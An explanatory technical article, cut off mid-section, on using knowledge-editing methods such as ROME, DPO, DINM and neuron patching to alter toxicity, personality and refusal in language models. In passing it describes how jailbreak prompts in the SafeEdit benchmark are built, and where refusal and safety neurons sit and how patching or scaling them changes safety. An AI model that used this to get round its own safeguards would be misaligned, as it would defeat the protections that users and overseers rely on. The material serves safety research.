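# Applying knowledge-editing methods to toxicity, personality and safety behavior in language models

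## What does a knowledge edit change, and how does a behavior differ from a fact?

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, is a family of methods for changing a trained language model's response to chosen inputs without changing its other responses. Researchers built these methods to correct factual answers. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that a model trained in 2019 may still name Theresa May as the British prime minister. Retraining a large model to correct one answer is rarely worth the cost, so these methods usually alter a small part of the weights, the numbers set during training.

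Since 2023, researchers have also applied knowledge-editing methods to behavior, including offensive language, compliance with harmful requests, personality traits and moral choices. Most of the weight-editing experiments use open models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their results apply mainly to small models. Researchers hope that a model's weights store dispositions much as they store facts. Assessing this idea requires understanding what an edit does inside a model, and the best-documented example is still an edit to a fact about a landmark.

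### How a transformer recalls a fact

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running state for each one, stored as a vector (a long list of numbers). This state passes through a stack of layers, 48 in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, and each layer adds two vectors to it. Attention adds information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds a vector that depends only on that token's own state. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction for the next token from the final token's running state.

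An MLP consists of two matrices with a nonlinear step between them. The first matrix and the nonlinear step turn the running state into the activations of thousands of neurons. The second matrix, $W$, turns those activations into the vector that the MLP adds to the running state. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the activations as a key and the resulting vector as a value. On this view, the MLP works like a lookup table in which a key that encodes "Space Needle" retrieves a value that encodes facts about the Space Needle. Some of the work on toxic language reads the same product neuron by neuron. Each neuron has one column of $W$, called its MLP value vector, and contributes that column scaled by its activation.

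Meng and colleagues based Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on the lookup-table view. This locate-then-edit method first identifies the weights thought to hold the target, then changes only those.

Causal tracing locates the internal states that a model relies on to recall a fact. It compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save its internal state at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which obscures the landmark's identity and lowers the probability of "Seattle". In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back the saved clean state at one token and one layer, then let the computation continue. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried much of the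 information the model needed.

Across 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, raised it by 8.7 points on average. States near the end of the network also mattered, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from them. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs.

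Meng and colleagues had to restore outputs across ten neighboring layers to get those two figures, because restoring the output of one MLP did almost nothing. So the evidence points to a band of middle layers. Editing a single layer within it rests on their conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store the fact equally well. Tracing also does not necessarily identify the best places to edit, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes in passing.

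### How ROME writes a new value

To make a model say the Space Needle is in Paris, for example, ROME needs a key for the subject, a new value, and a change to $W$ that makes the key retrieve that value.

The researchers compute the key by running the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random pieces of text, reading the neuron activations at the name's last token in the chosen layer, and averaging them. This averages out the effect of the text before the name. Text after the name has no effect, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The key therefore encodes the Space Needle, but not whether the rest of the sentence is about its city, its height or its architect.

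That makes the value harder to choose, since questions about the tower's height and its city use nearly the same key. Before changing any weights, ROME uses gradient descent to find a vector that, when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, makes the model continue the prompt with "Paris". A penalty term limits how much the vector changes the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the tower's location but not what kind of thing the model treats it as.

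The last step is a formula:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(k^T C^{-1})}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

$W$ is the second matrix of the chosen MLP before the edit, and $W'$ is the same matrix afterwards. The column vector $k$ is the subject's key, $Wk$ is the value it retrieves now, and $v$ is the value it should retrieve, so $v - Wk$ is the correction. The superscript $T$ turns a column into a row. $C$, whose inverse is $C^{-1}$, records which directions the model's existing keys occupy. In principle $C$ is $KK^T$, where the columns of $K$ are those keys, but in practice the researchers estimate it from activations on a sample of Wikipedia text. The denominator is a number that scales the correction so that $W'k$ equals $v$ exactly. Of all the matrices that satisfy this condition, $W'$ disturbs the stored key-value pairs least, measured by squared error. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added term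 is one column times one row.

Multiplying $W'$ by some other key $q$ shows what happens to everything else the layer stores:

$$W'q = Wq + (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^T C^{-1} q}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

The fraction is a number that measures how much $q$ overlaps the edited key. For example, let $C$ be the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula, and let $k = (1, 0)$, $Wk = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. The correction is then $(-1, 1)$. A key $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlaps $k$ by 0.6, so the edit moves its output by $0.6 \times (-1, 1) = (-0.6, 0.6)$. A key $(0, 1)$ has no overlap, so its output does not change. How far an edit spreads therefore depends on how much other keys overlap the edited one, and every affected output moves along the same line. An edit that pushes the Space Needle toward Paris can only push its neighbors toward Paris, or away from it if the overlap is negative, by different amounts.

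$C$ matters when existing keys are concentrated in some directions more than others. If $k = (1, 1)$ and $C$ is the identity, the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each overlap $k$ by 0.5. If the stored keys instead load nine times as heavily on the first direction, so that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, the overlap of $(1, 0)$ falls to 0.1 and that of $(0, 1)$ rises to 0.9. ROME therefore shifts the disturbance into directions that the model's ordinary text seldom uses. This may help or hurt when editing a behavior, because the result depends on whether the Wikipedia sample resembles the prompts one wants to protect.

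This algebra works with any linear layer as $W$, which is how *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* could extend the method to an architecture other than the transformer. In principle, the pair $(k, v)$ could represent a refusal or a mood instead of a fact, because the algebra itself assumes nothing about facts. Those assumptions enter earlier, in the choice of $k$ and $v$.

### How researchers score an edit

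Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the desired response to the edited input, such as "Paris" after the prompt about the Space Needle. Generalization is how often the change appears on related inputs that the editor did not use, such as a rewording of the question. Locality, which many papers call specificity, is the degree to which responses to unrelated inputs stay the same.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they compiled for the purpose. They count an edit as effective if the model then assigns the new answer a higher probability than the true one. They measure generalization by applying the same test to paraphrases, and locality by checking that the model keeps the old answer for nearby subjects where it is still correct. The table gives their percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these records.

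| | Efficacy | Generalization (paraphrases) | Locality (nearby subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The methods differ little in efficacy, since almost any method can make a model give a chosen answer to one prompt. Plain fine-tuning carries the new answer over to paraphrases, but also to neighboring prompts, whose answers should stay the same. Capping the weight changes protects most neighboring prompts, but the new answer then fails to carry over to half the paraphrases. ROME comes close to changing the answer for paraphrases while leaving neighboring prompts unaffected.

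The scores in the last column depend a good deal on the choice of neighbors. On zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark that draws its unrelated facts at random, every editor in the same paper, including plain fine-tuning, scored between 23 and 25 on specificity, and the unedited model scored 24.2. Testing locality on random inputs can miss damage that would show up on near neighbors. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so completing a sentence that begins with Seattle with the name of its iconic landmark requires a separate edit.

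Several other editors recur in the work on behavior:

- MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several MLP layers. After 10,000 edits to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J it reached 96.7% efficacy, where ROME, applied to one fact after another, reached 21.0%.
- MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, trains small editor networks that turn the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for one example into a more targeted weight change.
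- SERAC, from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, leaves the weights alone. It keeps edits in a memory, a classifier decides whether a new input falls under one of them, and if so a second, smaller model answers.
- FT-L is the capped fine-tuning in the table: gradient steps on one layer, with a limit on how far any weight may move.
- In-context editing places the desired change in the prompt and leaves the weights untouched, although models do not always follow what such a prompt tells them.

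*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that successive ROME and MEMIT edits increasingly disturb other facts in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that newer methods such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit largely reduce such side effects. A behavior change that requires more than one edit has the same problem.

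### What changes when the target is a behavior

An early experiment tested a kind of edit that falls between a fact and a behavior. In their SERAC paper, Mitchell and colleagues gave BlenderBot, a 90-million-parameter chatbot, edits of the form "topic: bananas, sentiment: negative". Before the edit, the chatbot said it loved bananas. Afterwards, in different samples, it said they were too sweet or that it was allergic to them. The edit still has a named subject, but it has no single right answer because any unfavorable remark about bananas satisfies it.

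Safety edits also mostly lack a named subject. They usually target compliance with harmful requests, and the hard cases are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, built the SafeEdit benchmark from 540 harmful questions and 48 attack prompts. A typical item surrounds a question about counterfeiting money with several sentences that promise the model a tip and then begin its answer.

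ROME optimizes its value vector toward one object, such as "Paris", whereas a refusal can be worded in many acceptable ways. SafeEdit pairs each attack with one safe response, which GPT-4 wrote to a set pattern of an apology followed by reasons. An editor that trains on the pair raises the probability of that particular text. Efficacy on the edited prompt cannot show whether the model has acquired a disposition to refuse or a habit of apologizing. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the usual alternative to editing, uses slightly more information because it fine-tunes on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so it also learns from what the model should not write.

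Open-ended outputs also need a judge. CounterFact only compares two probabilities, but Wang and colleagues needed a classifier to decide whether a response is safe. They found existing ones inadequate for their data, so they trained their own and put its accuracy at about 97%. The remaining error is as large as some of the gaps between methods, so a lead of a point or two on such a benchmark means little. Personality is harder to score. In *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o how strongly each response expressed the intended trait. Four human annotators who compared pairs of responses agreed with each other at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is respectable, but well below the agreement one would expect on whether a sentence puts the Space Needle in Paris.

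The scope of an edit is the set of inputs it should affect. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous even for ordinary edits, so they trained SERAC on examples of inputs inside and outside it. For facts, the ambiguity usually affects only borderline inputs, but for behavior it is central and reverses the meaning of the scores. If an edit to a fact about the Space Needle changes answers about the Eiffel Tower, the benchmark counts that as damage. SafeEdit counts changes to other inputs as success. Its generalization scores cover the harmful question without the attack, the same question under a different attack, a different question under the same attack, and a different question under a different attack, so an edit made on counterfeiting should also change the answer about selling stolen art.

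Locality tests then have to detect over-editing, where the edit changes responses it should have left alone, such as answers to harmless requests. As with the random neighbors in zsRE, testing on unrelated prompts can miss these changes. SafeEdit checked for side effects with trivia questions and news summaries, and also measured the fluency of the model's responses to attacks. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argued that ordinary instructions are closer neighbors of a harmful request, and added a measure of how similar the edited model's answers to harmless instructions are to the original model's.

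In terms of the update formula, the ideal key for a fact edit overlaps no other subject, while the ideal key for a safety edit overlaps every harmful request, however phrased, and no harmless one, even if it shares most of a harmful request's words. A single rank-one change could only do this if harmful requests had some direction in common that harmless requests lacked. There is some reason to think they do. Lu and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and their method, ToxEdit, depends on such a probe working. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and Meng and colleagues had already cautioned that what a probe detects may play no part in producing the model's behavior, which is why they chose causal tracing.

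### The missing subject

The most immediate obstacle is that ROME reads its key at the last token of the subject, and a jailbreak has no obvious subject. Wang and colleagues argue that a subject is difficult to pinpoint in attack prompts, which run over several sentences, and that the harm lies in the meaning of the whole context rather than in particular words. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT, which need explicit entities, do not apply directly to the task. Lu and colleagues give the same reason for leaving both methods out of their comparison. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) repeats the point but cites Wang and colleagues for it, so it adds no independent support.

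Neither of the two detoxification papers that make this argument includes ROME as a baseline, so the argument rests on how ROME works rather than on a measured failure. It is still reasonable, because even for facts the right token is not always the expected one. In a trace for "Windows Media Player", Meng and colleagues found that the first word, not the last, triggered recall of the manufacturer. When they moved ROME's edits to tokens before or after the end of the subject's name, generalization or locality suffered. There is therefore little reason to edit at an arbitrary token of a jailbreak.

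The objection does not apply to editors that work without a subject. FT-L and MEND start from the gradient of a loss on an input and a desired output, which can be any prompt and a safe reply. Wang and colleagues ran both on SafeEdit without needing a subject. Their own method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), chooses where to edit without using a subject, as does ToxEdit.

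Other researchers keep ROME and choose a subject themselves. To change a personality trait, Hwang and colleagues use a variant of ROME with "I" as the subject. Their template for a fact has the subject "France" and the new target "Marseille". Their template for personality has a question about what persuades the model, an answer that starts with "I usually feel more persuaded by", and the target "factual". Researchers studying moral judgments have gone further and treated the text of a whole scenario as the subject.

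These choices make the formula usable, but they also fix $k$, which determines what else the edit affects. A chatbot begins many sentences with "I", so an edit that uses the key at "I" might affect many responses. But the state at "I" also depends, through attention, on the preceding question, and the keys for two different questions may overlap so little that the edit barely affects other prompts. We can only find out which happens by measuring the edit's effect on those prompts.

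## Is toxicity stored in a part of the model that can be found?

The claim that part of a model stores toxicity can mean three things. The part may represent toxicity, meaning that its state differs between toxic and harmless text. It may cause toxic output, so that changing its state changes what the model writes. Or it may be the best place to edit to reduce toxic output. Locate-then-edit methods depend on the third claim, but most of the evidence concerns the first two. Research on editing facts gives reason to doubt that even good evidence of representation or causation shows where to edit.

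### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing results, averaged over many facts, to choose the layer that ROME edits. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts the success of edits to individual facts. They took 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME and MEMIT edit within layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of these facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then applied ROME to each fact at nine layers and computed a rewrite score, the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should score higher at layers where tracing finds more of the fact.

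Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing results did not predict how well edits worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Part of this is a ceiling effect. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so nearly all edits succeeded and there was little variation left to predict. But they also found no useful relationship when they scored edits on paraphrases or neighboring subjects, or when they switched to GPT-2 XL, so the ceiling is probably not the whole explanation.

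Overwriting a fact is a different task from recovering one, so the researchers also tried edits that resemble tracing more closely. They erased facts, strengthened them, and trained the model to give the right answer even when noise hid the subject, which is nearly what tracing does. Across these tasks and four editing methods, adding tracing results to the choice of layer explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance in editing success than the choice of layer alone. They tentatively suggest that because each layer adds to the same running state, an edit at one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. They still think tracing identifies the right token, the last one of the subject. They caution that their evidence comes from short factual prompts and two fairly small models.

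Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar gap for a behavior, truthfulness. In earlier work on Alpaca-7B, probes had identified 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up its attention layers) as carriers of truthfulness. Adding a fixed vector to the output of those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and random sets of 16 heads did much worse, which seemed to be good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best edit at each set of heads by training a tightly restricted weight change on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning across all heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough on their own, and none of them had a high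 probe accuracy.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a location is special unless edits elsewhere do worse. This is why comparing DINM's "toxic layer" with random layers matters. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) raised the same doubt about unlearning, the deletion of knowledge from a trained model, in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*

The locating tools may be at fault, though. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew in advance where the information was stored. They continued training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on text about six groups of invented people, and let the text about each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied several unlearning methods to half of the groups and scored how well the resulting changes picked out the right weights, where 1 is perfect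 and 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method that was given the right weights scored 0.915. The existing method still suppressed the addresses almost as well as the simple one.

The two methods gave different results after the researchers briefly fine-tuned the models on other personal data and prompted them again, up to 200 times per person. Models edited by the method with access to the right weights leaked the fewest email addresses, but the best existing method protected numerical data equally well. So location may affect how long an edit lasts, even if it does not affect whether the edit works at first. We don't know how far this applies to ordinary models, whose training does not confine anything to assigned weights.

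Two other papers suggest how locating tools go wrong. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes components that look up a fact from components that extract the answer afterwards. Edits guided by causal tracing changed a larger share of the extraction components, by the paper's weight counts, and the researchers think this makes the edits less robust. A location can also go out of date because later training changes the weights. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods are better at predicting some of the components that will matter after the update.

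### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium

Lee, Bai and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) looked for the source of toxicity, meaning offensive language, in GPT-2 medium. This model has 355 million parameters and 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each, about 98,000 in all.

The researchers ran about 560,000 comments, each labeled toxic or not, through the model and averaged the final layer's running state over each comment's tokens. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on these averages, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe amounts to one direction in the space of possible states, and the further a state lies along it, the more likely the comment is to be toxic. The researchers then ranked the model's MLP value vectors by their cosine similarity to this direction, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for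 perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, and kept the top 128.

A value vector makes some words more likely and others less likely, and multiplying it by the model's word embeddings shows which words it affects. Most of the vectors that Lee and colleagues list promote curse words, slurs or sexual terms. One in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" instead. These vectors are decent evidence that the model represents toxicity, or at least abusive vocabulary.

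To test whether these directions cause toxic output, they prompted the model with 1,199 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of text that draws toxic continuations from language models. They scored the results with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. The unedited model's average score was 0.453. Subtracting a scaled copy of the probe direction from the final layer's state reduced the average to 0.245. Subtracting the value vector of a single neuron in layer 19 reduced it to 0.305, and subtracting the main direction shared by the 128 vectors reduced it to 0.268. They chose the strength of each subtraction so that perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to between 23.3 and 23.6.

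These tests support a stronger causal claim about the probe direction than about the neurons. The subtraction happens in the last layer, just before the model turns its state into word probabilities. The probe direction lies close to the embeddings of curse words, so subtracting it makes those words less likely no matter where in the model the toxicity came from.

### The bypass account of DPO

Fine-tuning the same model with DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, somewhat further than any of the subtractions did. Lee and colleagues trained on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic. They produced the toxic ones by steering GPT-2 with the probe, so the training data already reflects what the probe measures, and it is less surprising that DPO's effects show up along the same direction.

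DPO barely changed the toxic value vectors. Every parameter vector in the model, including these, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training. The corresponding neurons, however, activated less on the same prompts. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic vectors. Many tiny changes in earlier layers add up to a shift in the running state, which then triggers the toxic neurons less. Those neurons would still write the same vectors if something triggered them.

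Most value vectors in the earlier layers moved in the opposite direction to the shift they helped produce. This is possible because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero. If a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and training moves its value vector by $d$, its contribution to the running state changes by $-0.1d$. Many inactive neurons can each add a little in this way, so no single weight has to change much. Lee and colleagues think DPO favors such small, widely spread changes because its loss penalizes departures from the original model.

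They also restored the toxic behavior, which fits the idea that DPO had left the capability in place. The same may hold for knowledge. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports that existing unlearning methods hardly alter the vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppress them while the model runs. Removing those vectors directly deleted the knowledge and made the models less susceptible to adversarial prompts. This is the best argument for editing a toxic region instead of training the model to bypass it, but the argument holds only if the region accounts for most of the toxicity.

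### How much of DPO's effect runs through toxic neurons?

If the bypass account were complete, turning the toxic neurons down as much as DPO does should lower toxicity by about as much as DPO does. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) tested this on four models. Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier work, is a co-author, so the paper is partly a self-correction.

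They trained a new probe for each model and took the 256 MLP neurons whose value vectors aligned best with it. They then patched these neurons by running the original model with each neuron's activation fixed at its average value after DPO. They changed nothing else, so any fall in toxicity comes from the patched neurons and their effects on later layers. The table gives average toxicity scores on the same 1,199 prompts, but these scores come from a different detector, Detoxify, and aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The percentages are the share of DPO's reduction that each patch reproduced.

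| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 (24%) | 0.488 (3%) | 0.482 (2.5%) | 0.455 (16.5%) |
| Four neuron groups patched | 0.139 (121%) | 0.278 (85%) | 0.260 (94%) | 0.138 (117%) |

The toxic neurons explain only a quarter of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, the model on which Lee and colleagues built the bypass account, and less in the other models. Using a stricter definition that counts only neurons whose value vectors promote recognizably toxic words, Yang and colleagues found between 3 and 59 toxic neurons per model. Patching these reproduced between 0.4% and 20% of DPO's effect.

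To find the rest, they computed how much each neuron contributes to toxicity, which is its activation multiplied by the extent to which its value vector points along the probe direction. Either number can be positive or negative, which gives four groups of neurons whose contribution fell after DPO:

- Toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations add toxicity. After DPO their activations are lower, so they add less. The bypass account considered only these neurons.
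- Toxic-aligned neurons with negative activations already subtract toxicity, and after DPO their activations are more negative, so they subtract more.
- Anti-toxic neurons, whose value vectors point away from the probe direction, subtract toxicity when their activations are positive. DPO raises those activations.
- Anti-toxic neurons with negative activations add toxicity, because a negative multiple of an anti-toxic vector points the toxic way. DPO moves their activations up toward zero.

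For example, suppose an anti-toxic neuron's value vector has a component of −2 along the probe direction. If DPO raises the neuron's activation from −0.12 to −0.10, its contribution along that direction falls from 0.24 to 0.20. This change is small, but the groups together contain 57,501 neurons in GPT-2 medium and 239,460 in Llama-3.1-8B. Across the four models, they make up between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons. In Llama the groups are almost equal in size, whereas in GPT-2 medium about 90% of the neurons in them have negative activations.

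As the last row of the table shows, patching all four groups reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. This is not very surprising, because Yang and colleagues included only neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen and left out the other half, whose contribution had risen. A patch that keeps every helpful change and drops every unhelpful one should match or even beat DPO. It is more informative that the patch needs about half of the neurons. In these models, DPO lowers toxicity through a small imbalance between opposing changes across the network, and the few toxic neurons an editor might target account for only a small part of this effect.

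A method other than DPO might still reduce toxicity by changing only a few neurons. Yang and colleagues measured what DPO does, and DPO may spread its changes out because it penalizes large ones. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that an edit can succeed in a part of the model that its usual computation does not depend on. The patching result therefore weakens the claim that DPO works through the toxic neurons, but it does not set an upper limit on what editing them could achieve.

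The analysis also assumes that one direction captures toxicity. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, most value vectors were toxic-aligned on some and anti-toxic on others, and the four groups no longer had a clear meaning. ProFS, a weight-editing method, treats toxicity as a subspace with several directions.

### Changing activations without DPO

Yang and colleagues then tried to copy DPO's effect without training the model. They sorted neurons into four groups by their alignment with the probe and the sign of their activations in the original model, because without DPO they could not tell which neurons' contributions would have fallen. In each group they selected a fraction of the neurons, starting with those best aligned with the probe, and changed each activation by 1% of its size, lowering it for toxic-aligned neurons and raising it for anti-toxic ones.

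The main drawback is a lower F1, which here measures how many words the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences share with the real continuations. Each cell gives the toxicity score, then F1.

| | Original model | DPO | 55% of neurons edited | 80% of neurons edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 / 0.193 | 0.210 / 0.195 | 0.203 / 0.183 | 0.123 / 0.179 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 / 0.225 | 0.241 / 0.221 | 0.241 / 0.196 | 0.045 / 0.186 |
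| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 / 0.231 | 0.245 / 0.228 | 0.216 / 0.210 | 0.199 / 0.188 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 / 0.221 | 0.191 / 0.223 | 0.125 / 0.202 | 0.038 / 0.179 |

Editing 55% of the neurons reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models. It also lowered F1 by 5% to 13% of the original score, a loss that Yang and colleagues call slight, whereas DPO's F1 stayed within 2% of the original. The edit did better on perplexity, which it left almost unchanged in Llama-3.1-8B while DPO raised it noticeably. I'd put more weight on F1 than the paper does, since it is measured on text that the edited model wrote. Editing 80% of the neurons nearly eliminated measured toxicity in Llama and Mistral but lowered their F1 by 17% and 19%.

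The edit runs while the model generates text, but one could probably write something like it into the weights. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 0.99 has the same effect as multiplying its value vector by 0.99. If each neuron stays in one group, the whole edit is therefore equivalent to rescaling columns of the MLP matrices. This would spread the change over about half of the MLP neurons, whereas ROME changes a single layer.

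### Safety neurons and safety layers

Researchers have looked separately for the parts of a model that make it refuse harmful requests. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B before and after DPO on data that favors harmless responses. They ranked MLP neurons by how much their activations differed between the two versions. Then, as the version without DPO generated a response, they replaced the activations of its top-ranked neurons with those of the DPO version at each token.

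Chen and colleagues report that replacing about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, restored over 90% of DPO's safety. Replacing the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. The 90% figure is somewhat high. A separate model scored the responses for harm, with lower scores being safer. On the main benchmark, Gemma-7B scored −8.2 without DPO, −12.6 with the neurons replaced and −13.6 with DPO, so replacing the neurons closed 81% of the gap. On a set of jailbreak prompts, it closed between 74% and 80%, depending on the model. The training method also confined DPO's changes to the MLP neurons, so the effect had to pass through them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning might behave differently.

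Chen and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Yang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues patched nearly 80 times as many neurons as Yang and colleagues did, and chose them by how much DPO had changed them rather than by the direction of their value vectors. DPO may well concentrate much of its effect in a few percent of the neurons without concentrating it in the ones that promote toxic words.

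These neurons also affect helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues trained models for helpfulness instead, many of the same neurons were among those that changed most. Copying the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons from the helpful model into the safe one made it more helpful and less safe in all three cases. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. Editing such neurons can therefore easily change responses to harmless requests.

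*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, selects neurons more strictly. A probe first narrows about a million neurons to about a thousand. The researchers then replace each remaining neuron's activation with its average on safe requests, and keep the neuron only if this reduces the likelihood of refusal by noticeably more than it does for 300 control neurons. They repeat both steps to find backup neurons that compensate for the first set. An edit that disabled only the first set could leave these backups active.

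In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in four chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. They put every request in a template that ends with the same words, so the final token starts out identical and any later difference in its state must come from how the layers process the request. In the first few layers, a harmless and a harmful request produced states about as similar as those of two harmless requests. A gap between the two kinds of pairs opened in the middle layers and then leveled off. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, multiplying the weights of layers 7 to 12 by 1.2 cut the number of harmful requests the model was inclined to answer from 29 to 9.

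Scaling six entire layers provides causal evidence, but it is a coarse intervention. Li and colleagues also report that freezing the safety layers during later fine-tuning preserved much of the model's safety, whereas freezing other layers did not. These layers are therefore important for keeping refusal intact, but the result doesn't show that they are the best place to add it.

Refusal might also be located in a direction. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Such a direction need not belong to any one layer or set of neurons, because many components can contribute to it.

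### Do offensive language and harmful compliance share a location?

Using toxic language and complying with harmful requests are different behaviors, since a model can explain how to counterfeit money without using rude words, and it can swear while refusing. The two could still share some components, but the limited evidence suggests they are located in at least partly different parts of the model.

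Chen and colleagues found that their safety neurons promote food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. They contrast this with the toxic vectors that Lee and colleagues found, and suggest that broad safety training involves more than avoiding toxic words. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different models and selected their neurons differently.

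The two kinds of representation also seem to appear at different stages of training. Lee and colleagues found their toxic vectors in GPT-2 medium before any safety training. Li and colleagues found no noticeable gap between harmful and harmless requests in the pre-trained versions of three of their models, and concluded that safety training creates the safety layers. But they measured overall similarity between states, and a probe might have found a difference along one direction that this measure missed. Chen and colleagues think that safety neurons already exist in pre-trained models and that safety training makes use of them.

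A direct test would be to find both sets of neurons in the same model, patch each set, and measure offensive language and compliance with harmful requests after each patch. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran this test. Yang and colleagues scored only continuations of text that tends to turn offensive, so their results provide little evidence about whether the same neurons would help against a jailbreak.

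## What does editing one "toxic layer" achieve against jailbreaks?

If fine-tuning only steers a model around the source of its unsafe answers, as in the bypass account of DPO, it may be better to edit the source. Wang and colleagues tried this with DINM, which changes one matrix in one layer using a single example. On prompts related to that example, DINM raised the average rate of safe answers from 43.51% to 86.74% in LLaMA2-7B-Chat and from 47.30% to 96.84% in Mistral-7B-v0.1. "Toxic" here mainly means complying with harmful requests, although some test questions involve offensive language. However, DINM also adds an instruction to every prompt, and that instruction matters about as much as the edit.

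### What SafeEdit tests

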